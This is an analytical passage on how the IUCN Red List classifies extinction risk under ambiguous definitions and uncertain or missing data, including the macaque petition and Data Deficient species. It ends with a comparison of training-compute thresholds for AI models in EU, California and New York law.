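In practice, assessors also have to decide which animals to count, whereas the organisers of an experiment can give everyone the same evidence. Hayward, Child and colleagues (2015) argue in *Ambiguity in guideline definitions introduces assessor bias and influences consistency* that IUCN's wording leaves assessors too much freedom. They distinguish subconscious bias, where assessors fill gaps in the guidelines according to their experience, from conscious bias, where they fill them to suit their values or interests. They trace most of the trouble to the questions of when a fenced population counts as wild and where a species' natural range ends.

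The Red List covers only wild populations. Under the guidelines, a population is not wild if it would die out within ten years without intensive management, such as regular feeding or veterinary care for most of its members. It can still count as wild if it is protected against human threats, including by fences that keep out introduced predators. But some Australian assessors excluded mammals behind such fences because they did not consider those populations self-sustaining, while assessors in New Zealand counted similar populations. South Africa fences nearly all its national parks, and its assessors counted the animals inside. Excluding them would have reduced the global count of African wild dogs by 5%, lions by 4% and cheetahs by 8%.

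The Red List assessment of the mala, a small Australian wallaby, was odder. Conservationists put 30 of them on an island in 1998, and that population has since grown to more than 120. The assessment included these introduced animals but left out several fenced populations within the species' original range.

Three cases from South Africa show how much such choices can change the assigned category. The three lowest categories, in order of increasing risk, are Least Concern, Near Threatened and Vulnerable.

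| Animal | Disputed choice | Possible categories |
|---|---|---|
| Bontebok (an antelope) | Whether to count fenced herds that may be intensively managed or hybrid | Endangered or Least Concern |
| Black wildebeest | Whether to count herds that may contain hybrids with blue wildebeest | Vulnerable or Least Concern |
| Cape mountain zebra | Whether to count all private fenced herds | Near Threatened or Least Concern |

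There were about 25,000 black wildebeest, but fewer than 1,000 were mature individuals in herds known to be free of hybrids. For the bontebok, assessors also disagreed about geography. Historical records put its range at 10,406 km², and some assessors wanted to add another 15,156 km² of similar habitat. Adding it would put the range above criterion B's limit of 20,000 km² for Vulnerable.

Some of the people arguing over these animals have money at stake. Game ranchers benefit if a species' natural range is broad, because they can move and sell animals more freely. Conservationists may hesitate to lower a species' category because they fear losing funding.

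Hayward and colleagues show convincingly that one undefined term can shift a species by several categories, but they do not show how often this happens. Most of their examples are large mammals in managed reserves, whereas plants make up about 45% of the species on the Red List. Their evidence for conscious bias is weaker than their evidence for ambiguity, because an assessor who sincerely regards fenced antelope as wild would publish the same assessment as one who wants to sell them.

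They propose numerical limits on how much management a wild population may receive, what proportion of hybrids it may contain before it is excluded, and how far a natural range may extend. They also want IUCN to publish case studies of difficult assessments and require assessors to pass an accredited online course. For species in trade, they want every assessment to represent opposing views and be reviewed by the relevant specialist group.

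IUCN has not adopted the most important of these limits. Under its 2024 guidelines, assessors must still judge whether managers provide "most of the food needs of most individuals" and decide how close an introduced population must be to the natural range. Exact numbers would probably make assessments more repeatable, though a single limit on feeding might suit antelope and make no sense for parrots. The team revising South Africa's national list partly got around the problem by working out the category under different combinations of the disputed choices to see whether it changed. This shows which disagreements affect the category, though it does not settle who is right.

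### Guidance, training and review

IUCN's main response to inconsistency has been more detailed guidance. For example, the standard map grid removes one reason two assessors might report different ranges for the same species. There is no before-and-after measurement of how much the guidance as a whole has helped. Cazalis, Di Marco and colleagues, in *Bridging the research-implementation gap in IUCN Red List assessments*, note that substantial discrepancies remain between regions and groups of species.

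The case for training is also indirect. Regan and colleagues called for wide use of training manuals after seeing how much their assessors disagreed, and Akçakaya and colleagues drew a similar lesson from Keith's test. In 2015, Hayward and colleagues complained that IUCN's training course was unaccredited and hard to find, but IUCN now requires online training. The size of the disagreement shows only that assessors need help. To find out whether training reduces it, researchers would have to compare trained and untrained assessors on the same species.

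The evidence for involving several people is better. Keith and colleagues found that consensus among assessors improved the match with actual extinctions, so the benefit was to accuracy as well as agreement. Ordinary review is weaker because a reviewer usually sees a finished assessment, and may be swayed by its conclusion, instead of making an independent one. Review can still change an assessment substantially. Hayward and colleagues report that when people outside the specialist groups assessed South Africa's endemic mammals, the groups needed several rounds of review to remove biases. Reviewers are less likely to catch a convention they share with the assessor. For example, an Australian specialist who thinks fenced mammals do not count will see nothing wrong with an assessment that leaves them out.

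IUCN also requires assessors to document their work. It specifies which supporting information is required for every assessment, which is required only under specific conditions, and which is recommended. This documentation lets an outsider find the estimate on which two assessors differ, although it cannot make them agree.

### A petition over the long-tailed macaque

Someone who disputes a listing can petition IUCN's Standards and Petitions Committee, which also writes the guidelines. Few cases get that far, and the committee ruled on only one petition in 2023 (IUCN, 2024). A dispute over the long-tailed macaque, a monkey widely used in medical research, is an example of how the process works.

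IUCN listed the long-tailed macaque as Endangered in 2022 because of a projected decline. The National Association for Biomedical Research (NABR), an American group that represents organisations doing animal research, first raised its objections with IUCN's primate specialists. When that failed, it filed the *Petition Challenging the Listing Status of Long-tailed Macaque (Macaca fascicularis)* (2024). That June, IUCN (2024) issued the committee's ruling, which addressed each disputed input.

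The assessors had used a generation length of 13.9 years, based partly on data from captive animals, which may live longer than wild ones. The petitioners calculated nine years. The committee chose ten because a study of wild macaques found that they stop reproducing by about age 24.

The larger disagreement was over surveys of a protected area in Cambodia from 2010 to 2020. The assessors had read them as showing a 50% fall in ten years, apparently by comparing the first and last counts. The petitioners pointed out that the researchers who analysed the surveys had called the population "stable". The committee rejected both readings because a curve fitted through all the counts showed a decline of just under 30%, and the researchers had used "stable" to mean only that the trend was not statistically significant.

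These inputs matter more than they might seem to, because criterion A measures decline over three generations. If a population falls by a proportion $r$ every ten years, its decline over three generations of $g$ years is

$$1-(1-r)^{3g/10}.$$

The assessors' figures of 50% and 13.9 years give a decline of about 94%, well past the 80% threshold for Critically Endangered, while the committee's figures give about 65%, which is within Endangered. The assessors evidently did not apply the Cambodian trend to the whole species, since they would then have chosen Critically Endangered.

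The committee argued that the usual test of statistical significance guards mainly against seeing a decline where there is none, while people making conservation decisions must also weigh the harm of missing a real one. This argument is reasonable, but the committee overstated the result of the Cambodian analysis. In that analysis, 71% of repeated estimates showed a downward trend, which the committee described as 71% certainty of a decline of more than 60% over three generations if the trend continued. The 71% includes declines of any size, so confidence in one that large must be lower.

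The committee concluded that the evidence as a whole supported the Endangered listing, but it criticised the assessment for poor organisation and emotive language, such as "insidious" and "ominous". It said it would retract the assessment unless the specialists submitted a new one within eight months. The new version had to set out the evidence region by region, include evidence against its own conclusion, explain how it had dealt with bias in expert opinion and state the range of plausible categories.

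In October 2025 IUCN published a reassessment that kept the species as Endangered. According to Aarhus University, the reassessment inferred that the population had already fallen by 50–70% over the previous 30 years. The same researcher led both this reassessment and the 2022 assessment, and the committee that had ruled on the petition reviewed and approved the reassessment.

The petition therefore improved the inputs and the reasoning without changing the category. It worked because the 2022 assessment had documented its sources well enough for a determined opponent to check them. But it took more than a year and a half and depended on a petitioner with a strong interest in the outcome. Most species have no industry with a stake in their category, and an obscure beetle placed in too low a category may have nobody to petition for it.

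### Automated estimates

If disagreement comes largely from how people estimate values, software might reduce it. Cazalis and colleagues reviewed 98 studies, published between 2001 and mid-2021, that used models or automated calculations to predict extinction risk or identify what drives it. In 25, researchers calculated indicators such as range size or habitat loss from data and applied the Red List criteria. In the other 73, they instead looked for statistical links between published categories and features such as body mass or human pressure within a species' range.

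Assessors have adopted few of these methods, mainly tools that calculate range from recorded sightings. By June 2021, they had cited one such tool, GeoCAT, in 8,921 assessments, when the list covered more than 130,000 species. These tools remove one source of disagreement, because two people who enter the same sightings with the same settings get the same range. However, Cazalis and colleagues measured only how widely assessors use the tools, not whether assessors who use them agree more often on categories.

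Much of the judgement moves into the choice of data and settings, because someone still has to decide which sightings are reliable, which habitats the species can use and which land-cover map to trust. Cazalis and colleagues see value in letting assessors adjust a tool to suit their species, but warn that this could reduce consistency and tempt assessors to choose settings that give the answer they expected. Fixed settings avoid that temptation, but if the default is wrong for a whole group of species, every assessor will make the same mistake, and their agreement will make it harder to notice.

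Agreement with past assessments is also a poor test of accuracy. Cazalis and colleagues recommend checking automated methods against published Red List categories, but those categories contain the inconsistencies that the methods are supposed to fix. A model trained on Australian assessments that leave out fenced mammals could learn to leave them out too, and would score well for doing so. Cazalis and colleagues suggest using only recent assessments with a high degree of certainty, but admit that these may be hard to identify. Models that predict a category directly also do not supply the estimates of decline or range that an assessor needs to justify it. Cazalis and colleagues think these models could be more useful for deciding which species to assess first.

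A new method can make the list less consistent if researchers apply it to only one group. Ramesh and colleagues proposed higher threat categories for certain birds and argued that too much protection was better than too little. Unless researchers reassess other species in the same way, a bird's higher category may reflect the new method rather than a greater risk. *An evolving IUCN Red List needs to be both innovative and rigorous* (2017), a commentary published on the environmental news site Mongabay, raised the same concern about diverted effort as Hakoyama and warned that exaggerating threats could damage the credibility of conservation.

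Cazalis and colleagues expect software to support assessors without replacing them, and they want the tools to be open source, with clear assumptions and explicit ranges of uncertainty. Such tools can make judgement easier to inspect, because a second assessor can change one setting, rerun the calculation and see whether the category changes. Assessors must still decide questions that the software cannot, such as whether a fenced herd is wild.

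## How the Red List classifies species when evidence is uncertain or missing

Clear definitions and good software help assessors interpret evidence consistently, but they cannot make up for missing survey data. Detailed data covering a species' whole range are very rare, and IUCN tells assessors not to let this deter them from applying the criteria. Akçakaya and colleagues describe three ways to handle uncertain or missing data. Assessors can skip criteria for which they have no data, since a species needs to meet only one. They can enter a range of values where they cannot justify a single figure. If the evidence does not support even a rough judgement, they can classify the species as Data Deficient.

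### Five grades of evidence

In its 2024 guidelines, IUCN sorts the evidence for each figure into five grades.

| Grade | What it rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Well-documented direct observation | A census of all known mature individuals |
| Estimated | A calculation with stated assumptions | Counts of singing male birds, scaled up to the whole population |
| Projected | An estimate extended into the future or to other places | A past trend continued forward |
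| Inferred | Indirect evidence in the same type of units | A population decline judged from falling catches |
| Suspected | Circumstantial evidence, or evidence in different units | A population decline judged from worsening habitat |

The grade of the evidence determines which criteria an assessor may use. Figures for population size, range size and the probability of extinction must be at least estimated. An inferred decline is enough for criterion B and part of criterion C, but a suspected decline counts only under criterion A. If the evidence falls below the minimum grade, the species does not meet the criterion, even if the figure is far past the threshold.

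Assessors can grade the same data differently depending on what else they know. If a fishery's catch halves, the decline in the population counts as "estimated" when the assessor has data on how hard and how efficiently people fished, but only as "inferred" when the assessor has to assume that fishing effort stayed the same.

Criterion A's low standard of evidence lets assessors use the only data that exist for many species. For example, they have used satellite data on deforestation to infer how fast forest species are declining. IUCN treats habitat loss as a lower bound on the decline, because a population is likely to shrink at least as fast as its habitat, and hunting or disease can reduce it even where the forest looks intact in satellite images. The drawback is that a species is listed as Endangered whether the halving of its population is suspected or confirmed by two complete censuses,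 and readers have to open the supporting documents to find out which.

### From uncertain figures to plausible categories

Assessors in the 1990s generally compared a single figure with each threshold. Todd and Burgman (1998), in *Assessment of threat and conservation priorities under realistic levels of uncertainty*, objected that single figures give unreliable results for poorly known species and proposed using ranges instead. Akçakaya, Ferson and colleagues (2000), in *Making consistent IUCN classifications under uncertainty*, developed a method for applying the existing criteria to ranges without changing any rule or threshold. IUCN adopted the method in its guidance the following year.

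The assessor first gives each quantity a best estimate and a range of plausible values. The range might be a 90% confidence interval, one expert's opinion or the consensus of a group. Suppose a species has declined by an estimated 40% over three generations, with a plausible range of 25% to 60%.

The method represents this as a *fuzzy number*, which gives every value a degree of plausibility between 0 and 1. *Using fuzzy intervals to represent measurement error and scientific uncertainty* describes the usual shapes. With a triangle, plausibility is 1 at the best estimate of 40% and falls in a straight line to 0 at 25% and 60%. If the best estimate is itself a range, the triangle becomes a trapezium. The values with a plausibility of at least $\alpha$ then form the interval

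$$[\,25+15\alpha,\;\;60-20\alpha\,].$$

This is the full range at $\alpha=0$ and only the best estimate at $\alpha=1$. An expert can supply these degrees without claiming to know how likely each value is, because they are not probabilities.

Next, the method calculates any quantities that depend on several uncertain inputs. One way to estimate the number of mature individuals is to multiply population density, area and the proportion of animals that are mature. Suppose a species lives at a density of 2–4 animals per km² in 100–200 km² of habitat, and 40–60% of them are mature. The low values give 80 mature individuals, the middle values 225 and the high values 480. The result is therefore uncertain by a factor of six, even though each input is uncertain by a factor of two or less.

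Combining ranges this way is itself cautious. If each range is a 90% interval and the errors are independent, the chance that all three true values lie below their low ends is $0.05^3$, or one in 8,000. A count of 80 is therefore much more pessimistic than any of the three inputs used to calculate it.

The assessor then compares each range with the thresholds, which under criterion A2 are 30% (Vulnerable), 50% (Endangered) and 80% (Critically Endangered).

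| Plausible decline | Category |
|---|---|
| 25% (low end) | Near Threatened |
| 40% (best estimate) | Vulnerable |
| 60% (high end) | Endangered |

The plausible categories run from Near Threatened to Endangered. Although the evidence is poor, it rules out Critically Endangered, because even the worst plausible decline is well short of 80%.

When several criteria apply, the method combines their results by taking the highest category. If the same species would be Vulnerable or Endangered under criterion D because its population is small, its overall range becomes Vulnerable to Endangered.

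The RAMAS Red List software automates these steps, as does a module in IUCN's database. Both can report a single category and the plausible range.

### "Precautionary but realistic"

The Red List publishes one category for each species, so the assessor still has to choose one from the range. IUCN divides the assessor's attitude to uncertainty into two settings. One is *dispute tolerance*, the willingness to leave out extreme values, which corresponds to $\alpha$ in the example above. A setting of one third removes Near Threatened from the range, and anything above one half removes Endangered too. IUCN recommends a value as low as 0 in most cases, which keeps the whole range, but it allows assessors to exclude unrealistic extremes, such as those that reflect an expert's bias.

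*Risk tolerance* is how far the assessor leans towards the more cautious end of what remains. An assessor with an "evidentiary" attitude lists a species as threatened only on strong evidence, while a precautionary assessor lists it unless there is good reason to think it is safe. In 2001, IUCN described a precautionary assessor as listing a species unless it was "certain" that it was not threatened. The 2024 guidelines soften "certain" to "highly likely".

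IUCN asks assessors to be "precautionary but realistic" and to avoid reasoning from the worst case. It suggests a risk tolerance of perhaps 0.40 to 0.49, which is slightly precautionary on a scale from 0 (most precautionary) to 1 (most evidentiary). The setting should be the same for every species on the global list, regardless of its economic value, its chances of recovery or the cost of saving it. National bodies may choose their own setting because IUCN regards it as an expression of values.

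This caution is mild, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a tolerance of 0 corresponds to the worst plausible decline (60%), 0.5 to the best estimate (40%) and 1 to the mildest (25%), with linear interpolation between them. A tolerance of 0.40 then gives a decline of 44%, so the species is still Vulnerable. It would become Endangered only at a tolerance of 0.25 or less.

But the same guidelines contain a more cautious rule. If the plausible values, excluding extreme or unlikely ones, span two or more threatened categories, the precautionary approach is to choose the highest. For a decline of 25–60%, that means Endangered. In 2001 IUCN limited this rule to cases where the software indicated no preferred category. Otherwise, the assessor was to list the preferred category with the range beside it, here "VU (NT–EN)". The 2024 passage omits that condition, so two assessors could agree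 on every figure, follow the guidelines and still list the species in different categories.

The choice matters only when a range crosses a threshold. In the 2025 reassessment of the long-tailed macaque, the inferred decline of 50–70% fell entirely within the Endangered range under criterion A, so the assessors' attitude could not have changed the result under that criterion. If it is unclear whether a species shows a second sign of danger under criterion B, the species may be either Endangered or Near Threatened. IUCN lets the assessor choose Vulnerable in such a case, although neither reading of the evidence supports that category.

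*A new method for calculating Risk Tolerance in the assessment* (Alonso-Redondo, de Paz and colleagues, 2013) presents an index intended to make the choice of risk tolerance less personal when assessing a region's plants. An index can make the choice repeatable, but the choice is still not purely factual because somebody has to decide how much caution each value of the index should produce.

A bigger practical problem is deciding how wide to make the ranges. According to *Uncertainty in classifying endangered species* (2020), IUCN's uncertainty module was still optional that year, although Akçakaya was trying to make it compulsory. There was almost no species with enough data for assessors to calculate a confidence interval, there was little guidance on choosing bounds, and some assessors preferred not to think about uncertainty at all. In a related method for judging whether a species is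 already extinct, assessors gave narrower ranges than seemed prudent.

A rule about how cautiously to treat uncertainty protects a species only if assessors enter ranges that reflect how uncertain they are. If the assessor in the example had entered 35–45% instead of 25–60%, the species would be Vulnerable under any attitude to uncertainty, and a reader would see no sign of doubt.

### When a species counts as Data Deficient

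A species is Data Deficient when the evidence about its extinction risk is so poor that every category is plausible. BirdLife International's *Data Deficient Species* describes these as species for which both Least Concern and Critically Endangered are possible. Biologists may know a great deal about such a species' behaviour or anatomy without knowing how many individuals exist or where they live.

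Assessors cannot label a species Data Deficient just because they are unsure which category fits. If the plausible categories run from Near Threatened to Critically Endangered, they have to pick one of them. They must also consider all five criteria before using the label. IUCN discourages "liberal use" of Data Deficient because assessors can often classify a poorly known species from what is happening to its habitat.

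The Red List classification of a species known from a single site depends heavily on whether anyone has looked for it. The table follows IUCN's guidelines.

| What people know about the species | Likely category |
|---|---|
| Nothing about its current status or threats | Data Deficient |
| The area is fairly well known and has no plausible threats | Least Concern, unless it meets criterion A, B or C |
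| Searches there and at other likely sites suggest no more than 50 mature individuals | Critically Endangered |
| Searches have never found it again, and there are threats in the area | Critically Endangered (Possibly Extinct) or Extinct |

IUCN gives the example of an island bird that scientists described from two specimens collected in 1851. Someone saw it in 1905, and an experienced bushman reported three birds in 1972. These records are sparse, but birdwatchers visit the two places where the bird may survive and would probably have seen a larger population. IUCN accepts the conclusion that fewer than 50 mature individuals remain, which makes the bird Critically Endangered. An equally short list of sightings from a forest that nobody visits would be much weaker evidence of the population's size.

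The rules also allow a small amount of new evidence to change a species' classification sharply. If all categories from Least Concern to Critically Endangered are equally plausible for a species, it is listed as Data Deficient, which is not a risk category. If a new survey then rules out only Least Concern, the Data Deficient label no longer applies, and a cautious assessor might list the species as Critically Endangered, the highest risk category for a species still living in the wild.

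The share of species on the list classed as Data Deficient rose at first but has been falling for about a decade. Akçakaya and colleagues think the likely reasons are better data and better guidance on using the category. Plants also make up a growing share of the list, so the overall fall does not show that every group has become better known.

### Models that predict the missing categories

Researchers have used machine learning to estimate how many Data Deficient species are threatened. *Predicting the conservation status of data-deficient species* (Bland, Collen and colleagues, 2015) trained seven types of model on land mammals with known categories, using information about each species' life history, geography and threats. The best model was 92% accurate. Labelling every species safe would have been right about 78% of the time, since about 22% of land mammals were thought to be threatened.

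The team's best model classed 313 of 493 Data Deficient mammals (64%) as threatened. Counting these predictions raised the estimated share of land mammals at risk from 22% to 27%.

Borgelt, Dorber and colleagues (2022) covered many more groups in *More than half of data deficient species predicted to be threatened by extinction*. Their model classed 56% of 7,699 Data Deficient species as likely to be threatened, compared with 28% of species with enough data for a category. Among Data Deficient amphibians, it classed 85% as likely to be threatened.

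Both studies suggest that missing data are themselves a sign of extinction risk. This is plausible, because rare species with small ranges are both harder to find and more likely to be in danger. But the models were trained on species that assessors had been able to classify, and Data Deficient species differ systematically from those. The science magazine Undark (2016) describes them as mostly the hardest species to study, often small, nocturnal or living in hard-to-reach places. The models may therefore be less accurate for these species than for well-known mammals.

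The direction of the error is hard to judge. A species recorded at only two sites may be confined to them, or it may be widespread in a region where few biologists work. These cases are hard to distinguish with a model that treats a small recorded range as a sign of danger, and it would overestimate the risk to the widespread species. Any inconsistencies in the Red List categories used to train the models also affect their predictions. The results are good evidence that Data Deficient species should not be assumed safe, though they support any exact percentage less strongly.

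### How missing cases change the totals

Anyone who wants to know what share of a group is threatened has to make some assumption about its Data Deficient species. Let $N$ be the number of living species that assessors have considered, $T$ the number they classed as threatened and $D$ the number they classed as Data Deficient. The three standard estimates are

$$\text{lower}=\frac{T}{N},\qquad \text{middle}=\frac{T}{N-D},\qquad \text{upper}=\frac{T+D}{N}.$$

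The lower estimate assumes that no Data Deficient species are threatened, and the upper estimate assumes that all of them are. The middle estimate assumes that Data Deficient species are threatened as often as the other species in the group. In its report on the Red List for 2017–2020, IUCN (2024) uses the middle estimate as its best estimate for groups it has assessed comprehensively.

The gap between the upper and lower estimates is $D/N$, the share of species that are Data Deficient. For birds, the gap is only about a third of a percentage point, because BirdLife International counts 37 Data Deficient species among the world's roughly 11,000.

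It can matter a great deal for less familiar groups. In 2015, Bland and colleagues reported that one in six species across the whole Red List was Data Deficient. In a hypothetical group of 6,000 species, 1,000 are Data Deficient and 1,400 of the other 5,000 (28%) are threatened. The table shows the share of the whole group at risk under four assumptions.

| Assumption about Data Deficient species | Share of the group threatened |
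|---|---|
| None are threatened (lower) | 23.3% |
| 28% are threatened, like the rest (middle) | 28.0% |
| 56% are threatened, as Borgelt and colleagues predict | 32.7% |
| All are threatened (upper) | 40.0% |

The share of species at risk rises from less than a quarter in the first row to two fifths in the last, although nothing about the species has changed. If the models are even roughly right, IUCN's best estimate is too low, because it assumes that a species' risk is unrelated to whether it has enough data.

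The Red List's headline figure of 28% threatened is a lower-bound estimate. It is the share of all assessed species that are known to be threatened, so it counts Data Deficient species as if they were safe. The figure is also a poor guide to species in general, because assessors have covered only a tiny fraction of groups such as insects and fungi.

### Objections to precaution

The main complaint about precaution is that it fills the list with species in no real danger. Hakoyama's warning about diverted effort and the concern about credibility raised in the Mongabay commentary apply here too. Akçakaya and colleagues acknowledge that a rule designed to catch every species at risk may also list many whose risk is negligible.

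Suppose that 100 of 1,000 species are in danger. A very cautious rule catches all 100 but also flags 30% of the 900 safe ones, so only 100 of the 370 species on its list (27%) belong there. A less cautious rule catches 90 and flags 10% of the safe ones, so half of its 180 listings are correct. The cautious rule catches ten more species in danger but raises 180 more false alarms, so it is better only if missing one species in danger is more than 18 times as bad as raising one false alarm.

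Many conservationists would accept that ratio, because extinction is permanent and a mistaken listing can be reversed. But IUCN's risk tolerance of 0.40 to 0.49 does not translate into such a ratio, so we cannot infer from it how many false alarms IUCN would accept to avoid missing one threatened species.

Caution enters a Red List assessment at several other points, even though the setting itself is only slightly cautious and IUCN rejects worst-case reasoning. Assessors may combine the low ends of several ranges, take the most severe result from five criteria and then choose the higher of two plausible categories. Each step is defensible alone, but together they can make a listing much more cautious than the setting alone would. To address this, IUCN has assessors record the full range of plausible categories and their attitude to uncertainty. A careful reader can use this record to undo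 some of the caution, but the listing itself doesn't show how uncertain it is.

### Objections to Data Deficient

Fear of false alarms can also lead assessors to avoid choosing a risk category. According to Undark, IUCN worried that assessors were using Data Deficient as a way out when they did not want to understate a species' risk but were afraid of "crying wolf". Mike Hoffmann, a senior scientist at IUCN's Species Survival Commission, said the category "has tended to be a bit of a dumping ground". The share of species listed as Data Deficient has fallen since then, which suggests that the stricter guidance may have helped.

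The more serious objection is that Data Deficient species may be neglected. Bland and colleagues warn that these species are likely to go extinct unnoticed unless someone monitors them specifically. IUCN officially advises against treating them as safe, and says it may be appropriate to give them the same attention as threatened species until assessors know more. BirdLife International makes gathering new information about them a high priority. But governments use the Red List when deciding which species to protect by law, and donors use it when allocating money. A government that protects only species in the threatened categories will leave out Data Deficient ones, despite IUCN's advice.

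IUCN could abolish the Data Deficient label and, as a precaution, list every species that carries it as threatened. If Borgelt and colleagues' predictions were correct, this would wrongly list about 3,400 of the 7,699 species they studied as threatened, while treating them all as safe would miss about 4,300 threatened ones. Because both errors are so large, there is a good case for keeping a separate label and using predictions to decide which species to investigate first.

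That case depends on someone investigating the species. IUCN says that reassessment is especially important for Data Deficient species, but its criteria specify only "appropriate intervals". They set no deadline after which a species must either receive a category or be treated as threatened, so a species that nobody has the money or interest to study can remain Data Deficient indefinitely.

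## Training-compute thresholds in European and American law

Missing data are seldom a problem for the first legal threshold applied to an AI model, because every developer knows roughly how much computing power it used for training. The European Union, California and New York all use that figure to decide which models to regulate. The EU sets its threshold at $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and the two American states set theirs at $10^{26}$. The laws also differ in what they allow above and below the threshold.

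### How the laws work

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators can assess with benchmarks and other technical methods. As a shortcut, the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training exceeds $10^{25}$ operations. That figure is unchanged in the text of 27 July 2026 shown in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

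Developers may contest the presumption, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The burden of proof is on the developer, which has the test results. For models below the threshold, the burden shifts to the European Commission, which can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of scientists. It uses the criteria in *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, which include the size of the model and its dataset, benchmark results and the number of business users.

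Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The act defines a "frontier model" as any general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Companies that train such models must report serious safety incidents to the state and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and languages. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summaries of their risk assessments.

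New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version covers the same models as California's law.

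| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than $10^{25}$ operations | More than $10^{26}$ operations |
| Can developers contest the result? | Yes | No |
| Can regulators add a model below the threshold? | Yes | No |
| Who can change the number? | The Commission | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Additional threshold for heavier duties | None | Annual revenue above $500 million |

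### The official reasons for each number

The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, call compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and describe the threshold as an initial one to be adjusted over time (Mishcon de Reya reprints the passage). In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission says the threshold of $10^{25}$ operations is meant to capture the most advanced models, which at the time came from a handful of companies. That is a reason to set the threshold near the largest training runs of the day, but it isn't evidence that risk rises sharply there.

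California's compute threshold has a longer political history. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists three influences: the AI Act, a report by an expert working group, and SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have applied to models that used more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost over $100 million to train. The Assembly committee defended the cost threshold at the time as a way to limit the burden on developers.

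In his veto message, Newsom criticized the focus on size, writing that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He then convened the working group, whose report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), pointed to the EU's combination of a default threshold of $10^{25}$ with other criteria. It urged lawmakers to ensure they could change the metric as well as the number.

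The legislature adopted little of this. It kept SB 1047's threshold of $10^{26}$, ten times the EU's, and the committee's discussion of scope gives no reason for choosing it over $10^{25}$. Late amendments removed smaller models from SB 53 altogether and took away the attorney general's power to adjust the law's scope, leaving the Department of Technology to make recommendations. Newsom signed a law with the weakness he had criticised a year earlier, though it requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have.

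The committee did explain why it used compute. It argued that progress in AI "owes mostly to 'scaling'", meaning the use of more resources in training, so frontier models are generally those trained with the most compute. If that is true, a compute threshold covers the most capable models even when nobody has tested them.

### The case for compute

Because developers can forecast compute, SB 53 can cover a company that has started training a model and "intends to use" enough compute to exceed the threshold. A laboratory that waits for capability tests learns a model's tier only after building it, and by then someone may have stolen the model or it may have caused harm. Counting operations also takes much less judgement than applying most Red List criteria. Two engineers with the same training records should reach nearly the same total, but biologists may disagree about how many "locations"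 a plant has even when they use the same map.

Both laws count the compute used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main run. The AI Act's recitals also include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which SB 53 does not mention. A developer that generates a lot of its own data could therefore have a higher total under the AI Act than under SB 53.

Outsiders also can't easily check the total, because developers usually keep it secret from competitors. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), commenter Vladimir Nesov recalled estimating that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about $3\times10^{26}$ operations. After Anthropic released some information in December 2026, Nesov concluded that several of these models had probably used less than $10^{26}$. If so, his earlier estimate was at least three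 times too high for those models and wrongly placed them above California's threshold.

### The case against it

Training compute does not measure how good a model's safeguards are. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below $10^{26}$, although in US government tests they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting round safeguards with carefully written prompts) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses to answer a question, and many models perform better with more of it.

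Companies can also game a threshold by stopping training just below it. In California, a company that stops at $9.9\times10^{25}$ operations has no duties under SB 53 for that model. Stopping just short is less attractive in Europe, where the Commission can still designate a model that falls below the EU threshold.

Developers can also avoid a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Technology's Legal Edge reports that the Commission's guidelines count the larger model's compute when determining whether a distilled model is a general-purpose model. That rule is easiest to enforce when one company made both models. If the larger model belongs to a competitor, the small model's developer may not know how much compute was used to train the larger one.

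Compute thresholds also go out of date. As hardware gets cheaper, more models exceed them. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. But as training methods improve, models can reach a given level of ability with less compute, so dangerous ones may fall below the thresholds.

A regulator should therefore raise the threshold over time to cover only the most advanced models, or lower it to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability. The laws are closer to the first approach. The AI Act says its threshold should reflect the state of the art, and SB 53 says its definition should apply to models "at the frontier". But a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains dangerous even when newer models are better at it.

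In its 2024 explanation, the Commission gives a partial answer, that society may adapt to more advanced models. Society could adapt to hacking if defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws. It is harder to see how people would adapt as quickly to a new pathogen.

### The lines tested on the models of 2026

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that undermine the committee's argument about scaling. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, and many used considerably fewer. It notes that these totals include training after the main run, so a narrow definition of training does not explain why the models fell below the threshold.

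The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent improvement in models came from better algorithms and that a $10^{26}$ threshold alone can miss capable models, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that reliance on this threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but does not require them to.

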